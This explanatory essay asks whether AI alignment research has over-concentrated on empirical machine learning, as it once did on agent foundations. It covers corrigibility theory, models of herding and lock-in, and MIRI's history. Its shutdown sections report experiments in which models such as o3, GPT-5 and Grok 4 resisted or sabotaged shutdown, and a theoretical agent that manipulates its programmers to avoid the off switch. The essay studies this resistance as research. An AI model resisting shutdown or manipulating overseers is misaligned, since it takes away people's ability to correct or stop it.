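# Is AI alignment now over-concentrated on empirical machine learning, as it once was on agent foundations?

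## Two approaches to AI alignment and the claim that history is repeating

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The field was very small at first, and its best-known early work was mathematics and philosophy about idealised decision-makers. Most alignment researchers now run experiments on large neural networks, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Some researchers say the field is repeating its old mistake by concentrating too heavily on experiments, as it once did on theory, while others say the evidence justified the shift.

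The older approach, agent foundations, is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, choose and change themselves, as a basis for aligning very capable AI. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals. Empirical alignment research relies mainly on experiments with existing machine-learning models. The difference is easiest to see in how each has studied whether an AI will let people switch it off.

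### Shutdown as a mathematical problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) took the first approach in *Corrigibility*. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit at the centre of early agent-foundations work. The group worried that an agent that reasons well about its goal has a reason to interfere with its own off switch, because nearly any goal is easier to reach if the agent is still running. They wanted an AI that lets its overseers correct it or shut it down without resistance, and they called this property corrigibility.

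In 2015 nobody had an AI that could plan around its off switch, so "Corrigibility" described an imaginary one. This agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It has one scoring rule (a "utility function") for its normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. The task is to combine the two rules so that the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does nothing to prevent or cause a press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

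A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it keeps working and 20 if it shuts down, and there is a one in two chance that someone presses the shutdown button. Its expected score is 60. If it gives up 5 points' worth of work to persuade the programmers not to press the button, and this cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, its expected score rises to 87.5 (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20), so the agent does it. If the shutdown reward is raised to 180, the agent instead gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explainer, derives the same results from casino gambles, since they require only ordinary expected-value arithmetic.

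The natural repair is to pay the agent, on shutdown, whatever it would have expected to earn by carrying on. For each first action *a*, the programmers add a correction to the shutdown score:

f(a) = E[work score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

E[...] is the expected value, conditional on whatever follows the bar. The agent now expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up even one point of work to change the probability of a press. Unfortunately, it also won't give up a point to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button, because the correction compensates for any value lost in the shutdown case.

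This rule can also fail in an odder way. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. Under the rule, the agent values each action as if the button were certain to stay unpressed. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 points and chooses to build it.

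Soares and colleagues left the problem open. They used the button as a toy model for thinking about correction in general and stressed that they did not plan to fit buttons to real machines. Theorists have continued to work on the problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot whose uncertainty about what is useful gives it a reason to accept being switched off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to rewrite goals that is meant to meet four of the five 2015 conditions, with an extension for the remaining one, which concerns successor machines.

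### Shutdown as an experiment

A decade later, when there were models to test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade gave thirteen of them a series of maths problems. Partway through, they announced that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's review of both literatures, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

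For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure. With no advance warning, the model complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team told it that a shutdown notice might come and that it must obey, the figure rose to 84%. When the instructions said that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, the figure reached 100%, and it stayed there even when the team added that a newer model would replace this one. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They did not rule out such a drive, and Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be a trick.

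Readers of the post disagreed about how to interpret the results. One objected that a model which blocks shutdown to finish its maths is doing exactly what theorists had predicted. They call this instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent reasons for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. On this reading, the clearer instruction only outweighed the model's reason to stay on for now. Another commenter replied that wanting to finish one task is very different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the latter. The data fit both readings, so repeating the experiment wouldn't settle this conceptual dispute.

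The theory has the opposite weakness, since its results are only as good as its assumptions. Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, according to which an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. One assumption is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad replies that a human request to shut down is a sign that carrying on may be dangerous, and that an agent with some regard for human wishes would not be indifferent to defying it. That may be right, but finding out whether training produces such regard takes experiments. Thorstad is equally unconvinced by the existing experiments as evidence of catastrophic risk, because they cover one harmless task and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model.

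The two approaches can also inform each other. One condition in Thornley's theory is that an agent should have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues successfully trained small agents in a grid world to satisfy it. Thorstad, who discusses this work, points out the drawback that such an agent will pass up any amount of useful work it could have done by running longer.

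### The main empirical methods, and a term that is easy to misread

Palisade's test is an evaluation. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations in order to explain or predict its behaviour; applied to shutdown, it would mean looking for whatever inside the network leads the model to tamper with the script. (The Gemini study came from an interpretability team but leaned mostly on the reasoning the model wrote out, which is much easier to get at.)

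Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on large amounts of data. Here it might mean rewarding a model for stopping when told to. Developers use post-training for much more than safety. The second International AI Safety Report, reproduced in part in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of improvements in general capability to post-training and other techniques used after initial training.

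Prosaic alignment is Paul Christiano's term for aligning advanced AI that developers build with known machine-learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. People often use it as a synonym for empirical alignment, but the term refers to the kind of AI being aligned and allows any research method. *PSA* (2026), a forum post, lists the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing a research bet of Christiano's. One reply to the post describes that work as theoretical but meant for language models.

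### A short chronology

- 2000s: In 2008 Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky published arguments that a capable, goal-directed AI would by default resist changes to its goals.
- 2014: In October MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presented corrigibility as a new problem area, and named three people as the institute's research team.
- 2016: Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. MIRI added a machine-learning agenda of its own, which Taylor et al. (2016) set out in eight research areas.
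- 2020: OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors.
- 2022: OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had post-trained on human feedback, and later in the year ChatGPT.
- 2024: In December John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem" of the field.
- 2026: *PSA* claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and several replies disputed the claim.

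### The claim, in four premises

"The field has made the same mistake twice" is a compact thing to say, and it packs in a good deal. For it to be true, four things have to hold:

1. Both periods were concentrated, with a large share of the field's people or money going to few approaches.
2. In both, the concentration came from more than evidence.
3. In both, valuable questions went short of researchers.
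4. In both, the direction was hard to reverse.

Premise 1 can be checked by counting, once someone has decided what counts as a separate approach. On its own, it is weak evidence of over-concentration, since a field that has found the right method will also look concentrated.

Premise 2 is an accusation about researchers' motives. Researchers choose topics partly for jobs, grants, the company of other researchers and the pleasure of visible progress, and these incentives can be strong when the evidence is weak. Wentworth thinks that most of the field works on what is easy, and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *What just happened?* that money, prestige and closeness to power bent researchers' reasoning about what would help. For the premise to hold, something besides good arguments must also have drawn people to theory in the early field and kept them there.

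The harm in Premise 3 comes from missing work, which differs between the periods. In the first, it would have been experiments on learning systems. In the second, it would be work on questions like those the shutdown tests left open, such as what a preference for survival would consist of in a language model, or whether good behaviour in a weak system is evidence of how a much stronger one would behave. Premise 4 distinguishes a lasting mistake from a passing fashion, since a few crowded years do little harm if researchers can change direction as soon as the evidence does.

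### The rival view

Many people in the field disagree that history is repeating. They point out that before large language models, an experiment on shutdown would have been close to worthless, because no system could understand a notice that it was about to stop, let alone scheme about it. Theory was most of what anyone could do. Then models arrived that read instructions, write out their reasoning and sometimes sabotage a shutdown script. Researchers could now learn about the problem from experiments, and they moved to where they could learn the most. On this view, a healthy field does that even if most people end up using similar methods, and it would have been embarrassing not to. Some who hold this view say the field's real failure was waiting as long as it did.

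The shutdown case gives them a good example. Palisade reported an alarming result. Another team rebuilt the test, varied the instructions and found a more ordinary explanation for much of it, and Palisade then ran follow-up tests. The other team could also check why the two sets of results differed by running Palisade's prompts in its own setup. The theoretical argument over the same question goes back to 2008, and people still dispute its assumptions.

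Another argument for empirical work is the record of machine learning itself. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) wrote that nearly all progress in deep learning had been empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expected the same of alignment. A long reply to *PSA* makes a more careful case. It supports more investment in foundations, but says it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental work on current models doesn't help. Techniques for supervising and understanding today's systems will probably still matter for stronger ones, and each generation of models brings the experiments closer to the systems people worry about.

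Someone who holds this view can accept premise 1. The disagreement is mainly about premise 2 and, to a lesser degree, premise 3.

The premises can also fail separately. Suppose that evidence drove the move to experiments, so that premise 2 is false of the present. Too few people could still be working on valuable theoretical questions, because a shift that was right overall can go too far. Or suppose that salaries and prestige were the main cause, but happened to draw researchers to the most useful questions. Then premise 2 holds and premise 3 doesn't. A premise may also be true of one period and false of the other, in which case the comparison holds in part. Premise 4 looks weakest for the early years, since the field did eventually change direction. Anyone who says that it was stuck has to explain how it changed, and whether it could change in the same way now.

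## What concentration, herding, lock-in and neglect mean

The four premises depend on terms that people often confuse. Someone who complains that alignment researchers all do the same thing might mean that a few approaches have most of the people (concentration), that researchers copied each other (herding), that other work would now be worth more (neglect), or that nobody can leave without losing too much (lock-in). A field can have any one of these problems without the rest, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Economists and philosophers of science have built small models of these problems, most of them simple enough to work through by hand.

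### Concentration

Concentration means that a large share of a field's researchers or money goes to few approaches, whatever the cause. A convenient measure is the effective number of approaches. Square each approach's share of the field, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

If four approaches each have a quarter of the field, the effective number of approaches is 4. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the squares of their shares add up to 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9. Tiny projects barely change the result, which is useful because counting one huge programme and a dozen small projects as thirteen approaches would overstate the field's diversity.

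The effective number depends on what counts as one approach. If half a field does theory and half does experiments, the effective number is 2. Splitting the experimental half into five equal specialities raises it to 3.3, even though the research hasn't changed. Where to draw the lines depends on which worry is being assessed. If all five specialities would fail for the same reason, such as results from today's models not carrying over to much stronger ones, they count as one approach for that purpose. The same goes for branches of theory that all assume an idealised agent. A comparison of two periods also has to divide both equally finely, or differences in the divisions will look like differences in concentration.

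A concentration figure doesn't show why a field is concentrated. If 100 researchers in separate rooms had the same strong evidence, 95 of them might well pick the same approach. Their field would be extremely concentrated even though nobody had copied anyone.

### Herding and information cascades

Herding means choosing an approach because others chose it, and not only because their choice is evidence of its merit. Copying is often sensible. If an able colleague takes up interpretability, that is some evidence that interpretability is worth doing. But *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a short model to show that sensible copying alone can lead a group to the wrong choice.

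In a simple model of herding, people decide one after another whether to adopt a new research approach, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint that is right two times in three. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the hints behind those choices. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Ana goes first and follows her hint. Ben sees her choice and can work out her hint. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses the coin.

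Now suppose both of them adopted the approach, and Cara, who goes third, has an unfavourable hint. Ana and Ben would both adopt a good approach 5 times in 9 and a bad one 2 times in 9, so their choices give odds of 5 to 2 that it is good. Cara's hint halves those odds to 5 to 4, which still favours adoption, so she adopts. She would also have adopted with a favourable hint, so Dan, who goes fourth, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choosers, so their choices give later choosers no new evidence.

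If the approach really is good, the first two people start a correct cascade 5 times in 9 and a wrong one 2 times in 9. In the other 2 cases in 9 they split, and the third person starts afresh. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore wrong with probability (2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. Someone acting alone on a single hint would be wrong 33% of the time, so a very large crowd lowers the chance of error by only about five percentage points. If 101 people had pooled their hints and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

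Strictly speaking, herding means giving earlier choices more weight than they deserve, for example by counting the tenth adopter as a tenth piece of evidence. Nobody in this example does that, but laboratory subjects seem to. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) reviews experiments that pay people for guessing correctly in a similar set-up. The groups waste information much as the theory predicts, and they waste more because people fail to ignore choices made late in a cascade. Some people also stick to their own hints when following the crowd would give them a better chance of being right, which helps those who choose after them.

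Cascades make it harder to judge premise 2, that the concentration came from more than evidence. Everyone in a cascade can truthfully say they followed the evidence, but that evidence amounts to two people's hints. Judging the premise depends on how much independent evidence supports the consensus, as well as on whether each person was reasonable.

Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one unfavourable hint after Ana and Ben have both adopted, the odds drop to about 5 to 4 and the next person's private hint matters again. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's hint can end a long cascade. They also calculate that when hints are right three times in four, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time, or 98% if about ten further hints become public along the way.

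Researchers publish their reasons as well as their choices, so a research field should be less prone to cascades than a queue of strangers. Cascades can still happen, because checking reasons takes time. According to the 1992 paper, few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's reception is likely to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters. Groups do eventually reach the right answer, according to Zollman's review, if someone may receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of other people's choices. Alignment has had few results that decisive, at least about future systems.

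### Neglect

A question is neglected if one more researcher would add more expected value working on it than on the questions now popular. A question with few researchers is not necessarily neglected, since some questions deserve few.

Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) explains how neglect can arise among people who reason well and don't copy each other. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models, and they all agree that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it. But only model-building could have solved the problem, and they never find the structure. Each chemist chose the method that seemed better overall, rather than the one where an additional chemist would help the community most.

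For example, suppose 100 researchers can work on either approach A or approach B. Approach A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 10) if n people work on it, and approach B succeeds with probability 0.2m/(m + 10) if m people work on it. However many people join, A's chance of success never exceeds 60% and B's never exceeds 20%, and each extra person adds less than the one before. Assume for now that the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

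If all 100 researchers choose A, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 54.5%. The hundredth person on A adds about 0.05 percentage points to that chance. The same researcher would add about 0.8 points as the first person on B, about sixteen times as much, even though B is the worse approach. The best split is 74 on A and 26 on B, which gives a 59.7% chance of success. B then has about a third as many people as A, but it is not neglected, because moving someone in either direction would lower the chance of success. The field is still concentrated, with an effective number of 1.6.

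These results depend heavily on how the two approaches' fortunes are related and on how promising B is:

| Assumption | Best split (A to B) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, B's limit 20% | 74 to 26 | 59.7% |
| At most one can succeed, B's limit 20% | 66 to 34 | 67.6% |
| Both need the same assumption, which is true with probability 60% | 90 to 10 | 55.0% |
| B never succeeds unless A does | 100 to 0 | 54.5% |
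| Independent, B's limit 5% | 90 to 10 | 55.2% |
| Independent, B's limit 1% | 100 to 0 | 54.5% |

To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, which is the most favourable case for splitting researchers between them. He gave each method a success chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people working on it, p is the limit of that chance, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If there are N researchers and method A is more promising than method B, splitting the researchers is best whenever ln p(A) − ln p(B) < kN. A split is therefore more likely to be best when there are many researchers, when extra people help quickly, and when the two methods are similarly promising.

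In the third row, both approaches rest on the same assumption and fail if it is false. If it is true, A succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and B with a third of m/(m + 10), so each has the same chance on its own as in the first row. But the best number of people on B falls from 26 to 10, and moving those 10 there gains only half a percentage point. Spreading a field's bets therefore works better when the approaches fail for different reasons. Two kinds of experiment add less protection than they appear to if both rely on future models resembling today's.

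Dividing people between the two approaches matters more than the exact split. In the independent case, any split from 50–50 to 90–10 gives a success chance of at least 58%. This helps because nobody knows the real limits for any approach to alignment. Kitcher defends his exact probabilities as an idealisation of the rough judgments scientists already make, such as that too many people are working on a method. In alignment even those rough judgments are disputed, and someone who puts B's limit at 1% can accept this arithmetic and still assign everyone to A.

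Kitcher also found that a field could do better when its researchers had less noble motives than when they had pure ones. Suppose each successful approach earns a prize, given at random to one of the people working on it. Researchers who care only about the prize will leave A once it gets crowded. In the 100-person case, they settle at 80 on A and 20 on B, where every researcher has the same chance of winning. The field's chance of success is then 59.6%, almost the best possible. So incentives can either spread a field out or crowd it together, depending on whether they reward uncrowded work.

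That fix can fail when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. If the first few people working on B achieve almost nothing, nobody gains by switching alone, and even prize-seekers may all stay on A. Kitcher thought heads of laboratories could help, because a director who switches approaches takes the graduate students along.

### Lock-in

A field is locked in when it would keep its approach even after evidence favoured another, because switching has become hard. Kitcher's crystallographers were not locked in, since they could have started building models right away. The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Research approaches can have this property too, because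 a popular one attracts shared software, training courses, colleagues and jobs.

In a simple example, newcomers arrive one at a time, and half prefer theory while half prefer experiments. Using the approach they prefer is worth 5 points to them, and each person already using an approach makes it worth 1 more point to the next arrival. Ties go to the preferred approach. At first everyone follows their preference, so the lead changes by chance. Once experiments are 6 people ahead, even newcomers who prefer theory do better by choosing experiments, so everyone after that chooses them. On average, one side or the other reaches a 6-person lead after 36 arrivals, and each is equally likely to get there first. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the mathematics, treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers. Under increasing returns,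 the walk is certain to hit one of them eventually.

Now suppose experiments have a lead of 40 people and new evidence makes theory worth 20 points more to everybody. A newcomer with a taste for theory weighs 25 points for theory against 40 for experiments and still joins the experimenters. In a cascade, one published hint was enough to make people reconsider, but here people make the same choice even though everyone knows about the evidence and agrees with it. Arthur concluded that the winning technology need not be the efficient one and that ordinary taxes or subsidies would not easily dislodge it.

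Lock-in can coexist with Kitcher's diminishing returns. As more people join an approach, it may offer newcomers better careers even though each new person adds less to what the field learns. Neglected questions then stay neglected because no individual has a reason to switch to them.

A field can be locked in without being concentrated. If half its researchers were mathematicians who couldn't write machine-learning code and half were engineers who couldn't follow the proofs, its effective number of approaches would be 2, but it would still be slow to respond if one half turned out to be wasting its time. A locked-in field can also be pursuing the right approach. Premise 4 concerns how a field would respond if evidence went against its current work, which is hard to observe until that happens.

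### Whether researchers should share less

In the cascade model, people receive hints no matter what anyone chooses, whereas researchers mostly get evidence about the approach they are working on. Kevin Zollman studied this second kind of learning in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), and his results seem to suggest that scientists can talk to each other too much.

He begins with four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on whichever treatment looks better to them, so two of them test the new one. It is better, but both get unlucky results that count mildly against it. If all four see both results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again,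 and because they learn nothing about it by working on the old one, they never correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers arranged in a ring, who each saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. In the ring, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few researchers, so someone usually keeps testing the new treatment long enough for its results to improve.

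Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman had made the two treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrinks to under two percentage points when the better treatment works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. The ring also hardly helps larger groups, even with Zollman's near-identical treatments. A hundred researchers who share everything reach the right answer 99.1% of the time, in about 20 rounds, while a ring of the same size reaches it every time but takes 1,977 rounds.

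So sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal options. The early alignment field had few people and little data, and may have met these conditions. But the simulations are a poor guide to the field in 2010, because the people in Zollman's model can run trials that bear directly on which option is better, while nobody then could run a trial to check whether theorists were on the right track.

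Even where the effect does appear, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results. A community can keep some stubborn or exploratory people on the less popular option, or ask for more data before it drops a theory. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman's 2009 paper motivated by the history of research on stomach ulcers, also finds that scientists with extreme initial beliefs can maintain a division of labour. But he finds that they may never agree if they also see little of each other's results.

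The explanation of how the mistake became permanent survives the criticism. Once nobody works on an approach, evidence in its favour stops arriving. The longer a field does only experiments, the weaker "we followed the evidence" becomes as a defence, because the evidence it collects is about experiments. The same was true of a field that did only theory.

### Telling the causes apart

A headcount can show that a field is concentrated, but not why. Its members may have reached the same conclusion independently, copied one another, or responded to the same salaries and prestige. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind and the field kept only people who suited it, which is roughly how John Wentworth explains the field's current state. Each explanation predicts different evidence beyond the headcount.

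One test is to ask people for their judgment before they learn what others think. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion should not tell the second doctor what the first one said. Similarly, capable outsiders could be given the same written evidence about several research approaches, without names or headcounts, and asked to rank them separately. If they mostly choose the approach the field already works on, independent convergence looks likely. If their rankings vary widely, something besides the written evidence is keeping the field concentrated, though the test can't distinguish copying from pay.

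Researchers can test for copying more directly by making an option look more popular than it is. The same paper describes an experiment in which putting a stuffed female grouse on an unattractive male's territory made more females visit it. A fellowship programme could avoid the deception by showing a random half of its applicants how many people actually chose each topic last year. If those applicants then favour the popular topics more than the other half do, they are responding to the crowd. Both halves would need the same information about jobs, because applicants would otherwise also use the headcount to judge where the jobs are. To find herding in the strict sense, the programme would also have to check whether applicants gave too much weight to late followers.

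The effect of shared incentives is easiest to see when funding changes but the evidence doesn't. Suppose a funder creates secure, well-paid posts in an unpopular approach, and researchers who had called it hopeless apply for them. Pay probably influenced their earlier choices. Similarly, if salaries explain the crowding, researchers with tenure or private means should be more spread out across topics. But if researchers keep joining a crowded topic even though it pays worse and makes it harder to stand out, incentives are a poor explanation and copying is a more likely one.

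Sudden reversals are harder to interpret. A large shift after a small piece of news may be a sign of a cascade, because cascades are fragile, but it can also happen when people judge the evidence independently. Kitcher opens his paper with imaginary chemists who all abandon a theory at noon on 23 April 1787, because a single experiment lowered its probability from 0.51 to 0.49. They applied the same standard to the same evidence, without copying each other. If a field doesn't change after strong contrary news, that is more informative, because it counts against both a cascade and simple evidence-following and suggests incentives or lock-in.

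Another way to look for herding is to compare groups that have little contact with each other. If they have the same evidence but settle on different practices, local copying may well be the reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss tonsillectomy, which doctors performed on millions of children, mostly without need. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. This test is hard to use on alignment researchers because so many of them read the same forums and apply to the same funders.

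It's too late to run blind rankings or randomised headcounts for the early years, but the documents remain. They are most useful for checking whether people who joined later brought arguments or evidence of their own. If fifty people give reasons that all trace back to the same two essays, the field has roughly two people's worth of evidence, and it has more if they reached their views by different routes and could explain what would change their minds. Documents can't show what would have happened under different incentives, so premise 2 will always be easier to test for the present than for the years when theory dominated.

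## How the early field came to centre on agent foundations, and how that ended

Most of the records from the years when theory dominated come from MIRI and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became MIRI's main funder and explained its decisions at length. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mainly publicised the dangers of advanced AI by writing for the public, trying to win over intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned mainly to technical research. A year later it published its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

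### Why theory looked necessary

MIRI set out its reasoning most fully a few years later in *2018 Update*, a post that Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote with colleagues. The post borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, in which people try to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newton's mechanics. They can build and test plenty of rockets, but they don't know where to point them.

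Soares thought AI developers could end up in that position because they don't need to understand intelligence to build it. Evolution produced human brains by trial and error. It selected people for passing on their genes, and people then invented contraception. Training a system hard enough towards one goal might likewise produce a capable system that pursues another. According to Soares, nobody could yet say precisely what it means for a system to "aim" at something. He also thought making existing systems more robust wouldn't help, because anything built on similar principles would be too opaque to align.

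He also thought that clearing up this kind of confusion takes a long time, because some ideas have to come before others. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. If alignment also needed long exploratory work before it could be formalised, a small group of theorists had good reason to start early.

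This reasoning also explains why the theorists studied agents with impossible amounts of computing power. *What just happened?* quotes Soares's 2015 description of MIRI's research as a search for what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game. But that power wouldn't help anyone write an AI that pursues its designers' goals, so something else must be missing.

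The most disputable step is the one about existing systems. In 2014 nobody knew whether neural networks would lead to very capable AI, and anyone who expected a different design had little reason to experiment on them. But someone who expected neural networks to lead to very capable AI, and thought researchers could learn to steer them, could accept everything else Soares said and still reject the agenda. Paul Christiano disagreed with MIRI on roughly these grounds. The reasoning also gave MIRI few ways to discover that it was wrong. Soares admitted that, for the time being, people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with few working demonstrations.

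### What the theorists produced

Besides corrigibility, these were the main results:

- Functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision rule everywhere that rule is at work, including in other agents' predictions.
- The Löbian obstacle is that an agent which acts only on what it can prove has trouble proving that a successor using the same proof system is safe.
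- Work on robust cooperation found that two programs that can read each other's code can each prove that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once.
- Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that let idealised agents reason about agents as powerful as themselves without contradiction.
- Logical induction is a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

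Soares readily agreed that machine-learning researchers weren't using any of this, and said they weren't supposed to. A few years earlier, nobody could write down a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Now somebody could, and he took this to mean that people were slightly less confused. This is a coherent way to measure progress, but outsiders found it very hard to apply.

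### Outside reviewers take a look

In May 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend a significant part of its research time on safe systems descended from existing machine learning. A researcher outside the institute later recalled that MIRI had made this work a lower priority and that the people doing it had left.

Open Philanthropy was meanwhile evaluating the older agenda. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematics and one with systems that reason about themselves. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided four of the papers among themselves, with two of them reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Everyone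 on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper on machine-checked proofs. They compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

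The review was serious but not neutral. All four advisers had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out that same year, so they were developing an alternative to the theory whose relevance they were judging. Open Philanthropy had also asked for work by newer staff and tried to avoid anything Christiano had helped to write, which may have left out stronger papers. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. MIRI could have used that prediction to explain away any bad review. Still, Christiano had thought about the problems longest of the four, and he was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

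Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2016). It had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced the award in September as its largest grant so far, to cover both agendas. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict, and partly because it thought MIRI's approach was highly unusual and the field would benefit from having people who thought differently.

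In October 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine-learning researcher. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work. It had also made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

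Kitcher's argument for dividing labour supports this sort of grant. Open Philanthropy backed a long shot because few others were trying it, which suggests that by 2017 the field's biggest funder already saw agent foundations as a minority approach. But a single enthusiastic reader strongly influenced the decision, because so few people were both able and willing to judge the work.

### A private bet, and its failure

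Early in 2017, before the larger grant arrived, MIRI moved much of its effort to what it called new research directions, while continuing its older theoretical work. Its researchers now wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks through many small corrections. Soares described this as attacking the same problems from new angles. He told potential recruits that if logical induction and functional decision theory didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either.

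The 2018 update also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares explained that the institute was in a hurry and that writing up half-formed ideas took time. He also thought a deep insight into safe AI might help someone build a more powerful one. He said that publishing interval arithmetic carries no such risk, because it puts bounds on the errors in a calculation without making computers any faster, but that probability theory was central to the invention of machine learning. He couldn't tell in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble. Another reason was that researchers had found themselves avoiding promising thoughts because those thoughts might be dangerous.

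He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because it would make it harder to recruit, raise funds and get feedback from outside scientists. Losing feedback was a serious problem for a group that outsiders already struggled to evaluate. In the cascade model, one new piece of public evidence can make people reconsider, and under the policy MIRI would publish less of that evidence.

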